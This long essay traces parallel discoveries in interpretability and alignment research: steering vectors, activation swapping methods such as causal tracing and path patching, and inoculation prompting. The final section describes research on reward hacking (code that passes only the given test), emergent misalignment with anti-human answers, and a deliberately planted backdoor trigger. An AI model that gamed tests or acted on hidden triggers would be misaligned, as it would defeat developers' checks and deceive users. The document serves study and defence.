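In this formula, x is the head's output and θ is the truthful direction. σ measures how much the head's outputs normally vary along that direction, so heads with more variation get a larger shift. The researcher chooses the strength α, which is the same for all heads. If θ were (1, 0), σ were 0.4 and α were 5, an output of (1, 3) would become (3, 3). Li and colleagues used the probes to choose which heads to shift and the difference of averages to set the direction. They also tried shifting along the probe's own direction and along a direction found without true or false labels.

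On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" every time, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. Their main measure therefore multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Two other language models scored the answers, and a human check suggested that they slightly overestimated truthfulness. The steering directions also came from the same benchmark used to measure the improvement. Performance on three other benchmarks improved by less, and those results are a better guide to how far the effect extends beyond common misconceptions.

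Both methods work by subtracting one set of activations from another and adding the difference back while the model runs, but most of the details differ. Turner's team used a single pair of prompts and changed the residual stream at a few tokens of the prompt. Li and colleagues used many labelled answers (though as few as 40 could suffice) and changed selected attention heads at every token the model generated.

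### Vectors in words, pictures and earlier language models

The central step was about ten years old. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting word embeddings could give meaningful results. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", and subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives one close to "Paris".

Researchers then used such differences to control what image generators produce. In 2016 Tom White described a "smile vector", calculated by averaging the internal codes of many smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces that weren't smiling. Adding it to the code of another face made that face smile. White noticed that the vector also made faces look less masculine unless the averages were balanced by gender. Li's difference of means is the same calculation, and has the same weakness if the true and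 false answers differ in some other way, such as length.

Language models came later, and at first researchers found the vectors by optimisation, adjusting a vector by computer in many small steps until the output was right. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier for each desired attribute, such as a positive tone, to adjust the model's internal values as it wrote. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues kept the weights of a small version of GPT-2 fixed, started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model output one chosen sentence. They called the result a steering vector, the name that Turner's team later used. They could also change the sentiment of a sentence by adding and subtracting these vectors. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues learned vectors that changed single facts in a larger model, GPT-J.

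| Work | How it finds the vector | Optimisation | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (2016) | Difference between averages of two groups of pictures | No | An image generator's internal code |
| Dathathri (2020) | A classifier's feedback as the model writes | Yes | Stored values from earlier tokens |
| Subramani (2022) | Adjusting a random vector until the model writes a chosen sentence | Yes | Residual stream |
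| Hernandez (2023) | Learning to encode a fact as a vector | Yes | Residual stream |
| Turner and colleagues | Difference between two prompts | No | Residual stream at some tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Difference between averages for true and false answers | Only to train the probes | Selected attention heads at every new token |

In the May post, Turner's team acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, and claimed only to be the first to do so without optimisation. They argued that skipping optimisation was quicker, since a researcher can try a new vector in minutes, and that it showed more about the model. An optimised vector might work by exploiting an oddity of the network, but if a plain difference between the activations from two prompts works, the model must already represent the property as something close to a direction.

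The post credits Jack Merullo and colleagues with parallel work in the same year. They took the vector that one layer adds when it turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and found that adding it while the model processes an unrelated text can turn "China" into "Beijing". They wanted to explain how the model retrieves capitals rather than to control its behaviour.

Later work combined features of the two 2023 approaches. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples instead of one, and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Li's method does both, but Rimsky and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream, as Turner had. Researchers have since also added steering vectors during training, a method they call preventative steering.

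### How independent the two teams were

Turner and colleagues write that Li's team developed its "similar method" independently. But they say two other projects "followed" their own work, which may mean only that the projects came later. These were Andy Zou and colleagues' *representation engineering*, a family of techniques for reading and editing activations, and Sheng Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors.

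Turner's team called Li's work independent, which is some evidence that it was, because a team has an incentive to present a rival as a follower. But Turner's team could not know everything that Li's team at Harvard had read. Li and colleagues do not claim independence themselves. In the June 2024 revision of their paper, they cite Turner's team and Subramani's as "previous work" that used steering vectors for style transfer. That citation does not show when Li's team first read Turner's post, or that the post shaped their method.

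The timing suggests that the two teams worked independently. The Harvard paper appeared only a few weeks after the post. If Li's team had taken the idea from the post, they would have had to probe every head in a model, design the intervention and test it against several alternatives in that time. That is possible, but it is much more likely that their project was already under way. The two teams also describe different routes to the technique. Turner's team first tried it on a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. They recorded the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese, and found that subtracting the difference from its activations made it behave as if the cheese weren't there. Li's team came from probing, and from earlier attempts to find directions that separate true statements from false ones.

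The teams had acquaintances in common, and both thanked Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. Li had also worked on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Nanda later changed that model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors along directions found with probes, and Turner's post discusses his result. So some of Li's earlier work had reached Turner's team through Nanda, but there is no record of the two teams exchanging drafts or code.

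"General literature" is a better label than "common precursor" for what the two teams shared. Both name Dathathri's work as an ancestor of their own and cite Subramani's, but neither credits either paper with setting off its project, the way Darwin and Wallace both credited Malthus. This makes the pair more independent than the two sparse autoencoder teams. The label would change if Nanda or Olah had told one team about the other's results.

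The researchers' degrees are not established for either team. Li's co-authors were all at Harvard, while Turner's included independent researchers and people at the University of Bristol, Anthropic and MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. Turner's group had studied the maze network and Li had studied Othello-GPT, so both already had experience of looking inside neural networks when they found their methods.

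Turner's team worked within shard theory, which holds that a trained agent has many values, each active in some situations, instead of one overall goal. If that is right, the goal an agent is pursuing at a given moment depends on its current activations, and changing the activations should change the goal. Turner had conjectured from the maze work that simple additions to a model's activations could change important properties of the model without retraining it. Shard theory seems to have helped his team find the method, but it was not necessary, because Li and colleagues reached a similar method through probing.

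### The forum dispute over novelty

Readers responded enthusiastically to the May post. One called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen", but by 25 May ranked training on human feedback higher. A commenter posting as Dan H thought people on the forum were missing similar work from elsewhere.

He had in mind *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors had released in December 2022. Their method trains a model further on a task and then subtracts its old weights from its new ones. Adding the resulting vector to the weights strengthens the model's skill at the task, and subtracting it weakens that skill. Dan H had searched for a comparison with this paper and eventually found one sentence in a footnote. He asked whether researchers needed to be concerned about existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins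 its future) to do relevant research, if a mainstream team with no particular concern about it had arrived at a similar idea months earlier. He also wondered how well the forum noticed progress published elsewhere.

Turner replied that the two methods were very different, since task arithmetic changes a model's weights and requires further training, whereas activation addition does neither. He also pointed out that Dan H had at first misread the post, because an odd formatting break made the related work section appear to cite two papers instead of 14. Turner then moved references out of the footnotes and added a paragraph comparing the two methods. Another commenter noted that task vectors need a great deal of computation on a lot of data, while a steering vector needs almost none. Dan H accepted that steering vectors were more efficient but asked whether they performed worse, and suggested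 that a reviewer would expect an experiment comparing the two methods.

A second critic argued more broadly that researchers had been adding vectors to the activations of image models for years, that others had modified language models along directions found with probes, and that these were all variations on one idea. In the critic's view, it makes little difference whether one edits weights or activations, since an idea that works for one usually works for the other. The critic also thought it matters little whether one learns the direction or computes it by averaging, because averaging is more or less one step of optimisation. The critic concluded that Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, and that calling activation additions a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers. Turner thanked the critic and expected the comment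 to improve the paper.

The Harvard paper gives some support to the claim about averaging. Li and colleagues observe that shifting a head's output along its probe's direction is equivalent to taking one optimisation step towards an output that the probe would label truthful. However, this equivalence applies to the probe's direction, and the difference of means is a separate choice. If one step is enough, the earlier papers had not shown this about language models, because they optimised for hundreds of steps.

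The second critic was largely right about the history, and Turner's own summary of earlier work did not dispute it. The August paper places activation addition in a table of earlier methods, and the first contribution it lists is to "unify past literature". The post's conclusion had instead called the technique "a brand new way to interact with language models". Both descriptions are defensible, because the first refers to the mathematics and the second to what a user can do with the technique.

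Task arithmetic doesn't answer Dan H's question about motivation as easily as he suggested. It and steering vectors change different things in a model, so they are not a multiple discovery in the strict sense. Subramani's paper is a better example. It had steering vectors, the name and even the arithmetic in 2022, so the forum's community was not needed for any of these. It is less clear whether the community was needed to find steering vectors without optimisation. Li's team did this a few weeks after Turner's, but they were also thinking about alignment, and worried that training a model to please human or AI judges might teach it to deceive them. These two cases therefore don't show whether people with no interest in alignment would have found the method without optimisation just as soon.

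The argument also raised the question of what counts as being first. Dan H defended the usual academic standard, which dates a result from the first public appearance of a full-length paper. He argued that researchers would otherwise race to post snippets before doing careful work. He was defending the standard on behalf of Schmidt's team, whose paper took months to write, and did not apply it to Li's team. Turner's team was the first to describe its work publicly, in a blog post in May, but its paper did not appear until August. The standard would credit Li's team, which skipped the blog post and published a paper in June.

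### Function vectors and task vectors

A closer coincidence came in late October 2023, when two teams released papers within about a day of each other on how a language model picks up a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow", even without an instruction to give opposites. Both teams found that the model condenses the examples into something like a single vector that represents the task.

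Eric Todd, David Bau and colleagues called their version a function vector. They ran a model on many prompts for the same task and averaged the output of each attention head. They then used causal mediation analysis, which measures the effect of copying activations from one run of a model into another, to find the heads that mattered. A small number of heads, ten in GPT-J, accounted for most of the effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. When Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream while the model read a prompt without any examples, the model often still performed the task, even in the middle of ordinary prose.

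Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson called their vector a task vector, although it is unrelated to the weight differences of task arithmetic. They gave a model examples of a task followed by an unrelated query, and recorded the residual stream at the arrow after the query, in one of the middle layers. They then gave the model a new query with no examples, and replaced the activation at its arrow with the recorded one. Across 18 tasks, including translation and naming capitals, the model kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, its accuracy was 10 to 20%.

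The two teams used different procedures. Todd's team chose heads by experiment, summed their outputs and added the sum to the existing activation. Hendel's team took one vector at one token and replaced the existing activation with it. Their main finding is the same, and the papers appeared about a day apart, too close together for either team to have worked from the other's published paper. They could still have heard about each other's work at a conference or through colleagues, and both could draw on earlier research into learning from examples. The training of the two teams is also not established.

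If the teams did work separately, the field would have lost little without one of them, apart from results only that team produced, such as Todd's list of attention heads.

### Whether similar effects mean the same discovery

Two teams can steer a model towards honesty with different vectors. They have found the same thing if each vector reveals the model's own representation of honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a vector's effect on behaviour cannot show that it does, because many different vectors have the same effect.

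Their argument uses a simple fact about linear maps. Suppose the later layers of a model respond only to the first number of a two-number activation and ignore the second. Then adding (2, 0) and adding (2, 5) have exactly the same effect on the output. The arrows that the later layers ignore make up what mathematicians call the null space, and adding any of them to a steering vector changes nothing that an observer can see. A real model isn't linear, but for small enough changes it behaves almost as if it were:

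output ≈ original output + αJv

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output responds to a small change in each activation. If the null space of J contains a nonzero vector v₀, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v doesn't change its effect, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

This argument has a gap, because J depends on the prompt. A vector that the later layers ignore for one prompt may matter for another, so a vector they ignore for every prompt has to lie in all of the null spaces at once. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large networks tend to respond to fewer directions than they have available, rather than assuming that the null space is large for every prompt. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much freedom is left in choosing the vector.

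They steered two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait they averaged the differences over 50 pairs of prompts, much as Rimsky and colleagues do. In one test, they added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. They measured the change with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average over ten random vectors per trait was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treated a change as negligible.

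This result is weaker than it looks. A random vector at right angles to the steering vector need not be in the null space, and the random vectors had length one. If the steering vector is much longer, as its definition allows, the change is slight. Turner's team had already found that GPT-2-XL is little affected by random vectors, even ones as large as a steering vector. Models seem to tolerate noise in general, which is less surprising than two meaningful directions being interchangeable.

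The second test bears more directly on the question of multiple discovery. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted one vector by taking the difference of averages and another by finding the direction in which the activations for the same prompts varied most. The two vectors usually pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, where 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite. Yet their effects differed by less than 0.2 in eight of the ten cases and never by more than 0.26.

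The most striking case was sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a similarity of −0.54 and an effect difference of 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as strong evidence that the extraction method does not determine a unique direction. But if neither vector moved the classifier's score very much, any two vectors would look equivalent, even if they pointed in nearly opposite directions. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing each steered output with the unsteered model's output, as well as with the other steered output. To support Venkatesh and Kurapath's explanation, both vectors would have to clearly shift the score in the same direction.

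Li and colleagues had found a related problem inside a single attention head. After training a probe to separate true answers from false ones, they trained a second probe whose direction had to be at right angles to the first. The second probe still did better than chance. They concluded that the head represents truth along several directions. Two teams studying the same head could therefore find different "truth vectors" that are both real.

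Credit depends on which discovery is at stake. Turner's and Li's teams both found that they could steer a model by adding a difference between activations back in while it runs. Similar effects are good evidence that both teams had this method, whatever directions their vectors point in. Showing that a model has an internal representation of truth, and that a given vector is that representation, takes a different kind of evidence. Turner's team made this distinction when a reader saw in their post an early version of control over the concepts a model uses. They answered that GPT-2-XL need not have a "wedding" direction at all, even though adding their vector reliably made it write about weddings.

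## Swapping activations between model runs, 2020 to 2022

Todd and colleagues found the attention heads behind their function vectors by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Other researchers had described this operation under at least five names between 2020 and 2022: causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing. Most of the later papers cite the earlier ones, and some share authors, so the different names are not good evidence of separate discoveries.

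### A swap, step by step

To swap activations, a researcher runs a model on one input and records an activation, then runs the model on a second input and overwrites the same activation with the recorded one. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher checks how the output changes. Steering differs in that it adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three digits. Suppose we think it adds the first two, stores the sum at some internal location, and then adds the third. Given (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it outputs 15, and the location should hold 9. We run (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at that location with the one recorded from the (4, 5, 6) run. If we are right, the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the location held only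 the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network ignored the location, the output would still be 6. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls (1, 2, 3) the base input and (4, 5, 6) the source input.

A probe could not settle this because it might read the sum correctly from the location even if no later layer used it. The first two teams to publish on swapping both gave this as a reason for intervening on the model instead.

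### Two papers in April 2020

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) investigated which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias from the prompt to the output. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

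They then used causal mediation analysis, a technique from fields such as medicine, to split this effect into direct and indirect parts. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is called a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated each neuron or attention head as a mediator. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they used "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. A researcher can run a model as many times as they like, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug.

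In the smallest standard GPT-2, swapping 10 attention heads had as much effect as swapping all 144 on sentences that test how a model interprets pronouns. Most of the heads that mattered were in the middle layers.

In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, asked whether BERT had learned how negation reverses entailment. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but not holding plants entails not holding flowers. A simple algorithm works out how the two words are related and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". The researchers looked for a place in BERT that stored the relation between the words. They took a vector from BERT's run on one pair of sentences and put it in the same place during a run on another pair. If the vector stored the relation, BERT's answer should flip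 when the two pairs had opposite word relations and stay the same otherwise. They called this an interchange intervention.

They had 2,678 pairs of sentences and tried every combination at the most promising of 36 locations, about 7 million swaps. The largest group of examples in which the swaps behaved as the algorithm predicts had 98 members, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. These groups are a small part of the data, which fits the word "partially" in the title. But if the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below one in a hundred million. Their search took shortcuts, so it may have missed larger groups.

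Geiger, Richardson and Potts described their method as "not yet formally grounded". Geiger, Lu and colleagues supplied the grounding a year later with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. For the adding network, the simple model is the two-step recipe, which is a faithful summary if every swap inside the network gives the same answer as the matching swap in the recipe. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs of inputs to check for each location.

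They applied the test to sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88.5% of these problems right, and an older type of network got 46.3%. BERT also matched the hypothesised algorithm on much larger sets of examples than the older network did. Probes detected the information they were trained to detect at nearly every location in BERT, but swaps showed that the model used it at only a few.

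### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", which usually makes the prediction wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes much more likely, that activation must carry information about the fact.

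Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Figures in the paper's appendix imply a recovery of about 6.5 points, but either number is large for one vector. Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the neuron blocks and the attention heads separately, over ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, the neuron blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, so the researchers concluded that the neuron blocks in the middle layers recall the fact.

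Restoring an activation from the same sentence shows that the location matters, but doesn't show what information it holds. Meng and colleagues therefore also tested their conclusion by editing the weights of a single MLP layer to insert a false fact. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the middle layers at the last token of the subject.

### Path patching and causal scrubbing

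Redwood Research, an AI alignment organisation, produced two more versions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to fully explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their source inputs were similar sentences with three unrelated names, which remove the information the model needs.

An ordinary swap, which Wang and colleagues call activation patching, changes everything that depends on the swapped activation, while path patching changes only the chosen routes. Suppose head A raises Mary's lead over John by 3 points directly and by another 2 points through its influence on head B. Swapping A's output everywhere reduces her lead by 5 points. If the swap reaches only the final output, while B still receives A's original signal, it reduces her lead by 3. Wang and colleagues repeated this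 from the output backwards and identified 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name.

With the rest of the attention heads knocked out, these 26 heads achieved 87% of the full model's average lead for the right name. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. They included these backup heads in the 26, but the account was still incomplete. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head version and the full model very differently.

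Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a way to test whether an explanation like this is right. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple diagram of calculations and specifies which part of the model performs each one. Suppose one part is supposed to check whether the first number in the input exceeds 3. The check gives the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so exchanging that part's activations between them should make no difference. If another part is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation could come from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making random replacements of both kinds wherever the explanation permits them. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before.

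Redwood applied this to a small transformer that predicts whether a string of brackets is balanced. One claim it tested was that only three heads pass important information directly to the output. According to this claim, two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.

### Who knew of whom

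The table lists the swapping papers that each team names among its predecessors or in comparisons.

| Work | Where the replacement activation comes from | Earlier swapping work it names |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, April 2020 | The same sentence with "man" for "nurse" | None |
| Geiger, Richardson and Potts, April 2020 | Another example from the dataset | Vig |
| Geiger, Lu and colleagues, June 2021 | Another example from the dataset | Vig, Geiger (2020) |
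| Meng and colleagues, February 2022 | The same sentence without noise | Vig |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | A similar sentence with three other names | Vig, Geiger (2021), Meng |
| Redwood's causal scrubbing, 2022 | Random inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | Meng, Wang |

Only the two papers from April 2020 could be a multiple discovery of the swap itself. Vig and colleagues call mediation analysis "an unexplored formulation" for interpreting deep language models, and compare their work with three other recent ways of intervening on a network. One of these, by Giulianelli and others in 2018, had already changed a model's activations while it ran, but it used a probe to choose the change instead of copying activations from another run. Geiger, Richardson and Potts cite Vig's paper in the November 2020 version of their own, so they knew of it by then, but it is unclear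 whether they knew of it when they devised their experiment.

The two teams also shared precursors. Both cite a 2019 survey by Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass for the point that probes cannot show what a model uses, and a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl on causal effects. Belinkov was also one of Vig's co-authors. The right label for this pair is therefore "common precursor", unless one team turns out to have seen the other's work before April.

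The 2022 papers develop the swap further. Belinkov also co-wrote Meng's paper, which presents causal tracing as an extension of Vig's approach. It cites no paper by Geiger, even in a revision that cites work from October 2022, so the two lines of research could proceed separately for two years. Wang and colleagues say that path patching generalises Vig's method. Buck Shlegeris co-wrote that paper and, with Chan, Garriga-Alonso and five others, Redwood's post *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Wang and colleagues also thank three of his seven co-authors on the post for feedback. The post's opening comparison covers causal tracing and names neither Vig nor Geiger, but Shlegeris had co-written a paper that cites both.

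### What the discoverers had worked on

The papers give their authors' affiliations but not their degrees, which are not established for any of the five groups. Earlier publications show what some of them had worked on. Thomas Icard, a co-author of the 2021 Stanford paper, had published on the logic of natural language since 2012. Geiger, Richardson and Potts credit his 2017 paper about treating programs as causal models with the insight behind their experiment. Belinkov had studied what translation systems learn about the structure of words. It is not established which of the Vig paper's nine authors brought in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, or whether any of them had trained in it.

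The first two teams were studying gender bias and the logic of sentences. Redwood, the alignment group, began using activation swapping in 2022, and by then Meng's team had an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. In the dispute over steering vectors, Dan H had asked whether relevant work had to come from people concerned about existential risk. Activation swapping supports his side better than task arithmetic did, because alignment researchers adopted the same operation that the earlier teams had described.

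### One method or several

Geiger's group later argued that a single formal theory can be the foundation for this whole area of research. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) revised for a journal, treats interchange interventions as central to the theory. The theory also covers swaps that depend on the results of earlier swaps, and swaps of information spread over many neurons.

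Vig's indirect effect is an interchange intervention with the "nurse" sentence as the base and the "man" sentence as the source. In causal tracing, the base is the noisy sentence and the source is the clean one. Path patching restricts where the new value goes, and causal scrubbing chains many swaps together.

But *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found "little unity in the field" and proposed a different common foundation, causal mediation analysis, which Vig's team had used. If two theories can each account for all five methods, the fact that the methods fit one of them is weak evidence that the teams found the same thing. The theory also came after the experiments, since Geiger's group used interchange interventions before it had formal grounds for them. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the same order of events.

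The teams used the same operation to answer different questions. Vig, Meng and Wang measured how much of an effect passes through some part of a model. Geiger's group tested whether a part holds a particular value, and Redwood tested whether an entire explanation holds up. A researcher with only Vig's method could have found an important head without learning what it computes. It therefore makes sense to credit the operation to the two teams of 2020, and the separate tests to the people who designed them.

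### What causal inference contributed

Vig's team used a precise method from causal inference to separate direct from indirect effects, and Meng's team adopted it. To test whether a restored activation worked through the neuron blocks, they froze those blocks at their noisy values, citing Pearl's work on path-specific effects. Some months later, Wang and colleagues reached a similar idea, path patching, and presented it as a technique they had designed. Reading Pearl more closely might have saved them some effort, but there is no sign that their results suffered.

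For Geiger's group, success means that a recipe passes every swap, which proves it is a faithful summary of the network. Redwood's test, causal scrubbing, is weaker. In the adding network, it would replace the stored sum of 1 and 2 with the sum of 2 and 1 from another input, and the answer should stay at 6. The answer would also stay at 6 if the network did not use that location, so the test has to randomise everything that is irrelevant under the explanation at the same time. Redwood acknowledges that its test cannot rule out every wrong explanation, but considers it good enough for its purposes.

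In practice the guarantee has been less useful than it sounds, because real networks did not pass every swap. Geiger's group had to look for subsets of the data on which the match was perfect. The likelier harm to Redwood was duplicated work. Redwood complained in its post that researchers judged explanations by ad hoc methods, but Geiger's group had published a systematic procedure more than a year earlier.

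A team that knew causal inference could also choose a poor comparison. Redwood objected that the noise in causal tracing puts a model in a state it would never normally be in, and may do nothing if the activations are much larger than the noise. Meng and colleagues had found that their results held up under several kinds of noise, but that the effects became very small when the noise was too weak. Redwood instead proposed taking replacement activations from the model's runs on other real inputs, as Vig and Geiger had done in 2020.

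## Inoculation prompting, 2025

Two alignment teams independently found that a model picks up less of a bad habit from its training examples if the training prompts ask for that habit. In 2025, before either team had published, they learned of each other's work. They agreed to call the method inoculation prompting and released their papers on the same day in October.

### How the method works

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a task by training it further on prompts paired with the responses it should learn to give. The model often learns things from these responses that nobody intended. Suppose the examples are Python problems, each with a test that a correct program should pass. One problem asks for a function that returns the first element of each list it receives, and its test requires the lists (1, 2) and (3) to give 1 and 3. A program that always returns 1 and 3 passes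 the test without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model trained on thousands of such programs learns some Python, but it also learns to cheat.

Replacing the bad solutions is the obvious remedy, but it can be expensive. Inoculation prompting keeps them and adds an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Researchers then train the model as usual and leave the instruction out at test time. The model cheats less than it would have after ordinary training.

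Both teams explain this by how much is left for training to change. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model assigns a low probability to the desired response, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If a model would cheat with probability 0.02 on a plain prompt, the loss for cheating is about 3.9. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, so training does little to make the model cheat more in general. The instruction doesn't supply the Python code, so the model still has to learn to write it.

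### Tan's experiments

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with two traits that are easy to count. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school maths questions with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. When they trained it with the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less. This did not happen in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

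They then turned to emergent misalignment. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also become hostile in conversations unrelated to code, for example by promoting anti-human views. Tan and colleagues produced the same effect with insecure code, reward hacking, and a new dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the hostile answers, and the models kept the narrow habit they had been taught.

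The third case is odd because the answers about recorder solos aren't evil. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on them still shifts the model away from its usual helpful character, and that the prompt accounts for this shift in advance.

The prompt's meaning mattered. A prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The team also built a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, by mixing 6,000 insecure examples containing a special token with 6,000 secure examples without it. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when an unusual token appears mostly disabled the backdoor, even though the prompt didn't name the token. A prompt describing an assistant that is simply evil was much less effective.

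Another experiment tested whether a prompt works through what the model already associates with it. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" inoculated against capitals less well than an instruction to write in capitals. The results therefore only partly support the explanation.

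Tan and colleagues also tried the method on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a love of owls, from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They describe these results only as "signs of life".

### Wichers's experiments

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, focused more on whether the model still learned the useful skill. They used smaller, open models in four settings and averaged most results over at least five training runs.

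| Setting | Wanted skill | Unwanted behaviour | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Correct programs | Programs that pass only the given test | Two of four prompts left the model better at coding than before training, though every example cheated |
| Restaurant reviews | Predicting a score from 0 to 4 | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
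| Greatest common divisors | Solving the problem | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced agreement, at a small cost in accuracy on these problems |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Persuasive replies | Harassing replies | Four of five prompts lowered the harassment score compared with a baseline |

The baseline was an existing technique that does not change training and adds a safety instruction only at test time. Wichers and colleagues also trained with unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", which worked much less well.

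They found that, as a rule of thumb, the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tends to work. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, so the rule couldn't be used to choose between them, although several still worked. Small changes in wording could have large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

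Inoculation prompting also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to, and in preliminary experiments longer training weakened the method's effect.

The two papers report conflicting results on data that is only partly bad. Wichers and colleagues added the same cheating instruction to every example in a dataset where half the solutions were correct, and the method still worked well. Tan's backdoor experiment suggested that a prompt has to fit the whole dataset. A single team might not have found this conflict. Members of both teams discussed it in the comments on the announcement of their papers, and a member of Wichers's team proposed further experiments.

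### One name and one release date

According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late for merging the projects to make sense, but they could still agree on a name and a release date. Tan's group proposed the name, and Wichers and colleagues credit Tan with it in their acknowledgements. In the announcement, the groups thank everyone involved for placing "a higher priority on object-level impact than personal accreditation".

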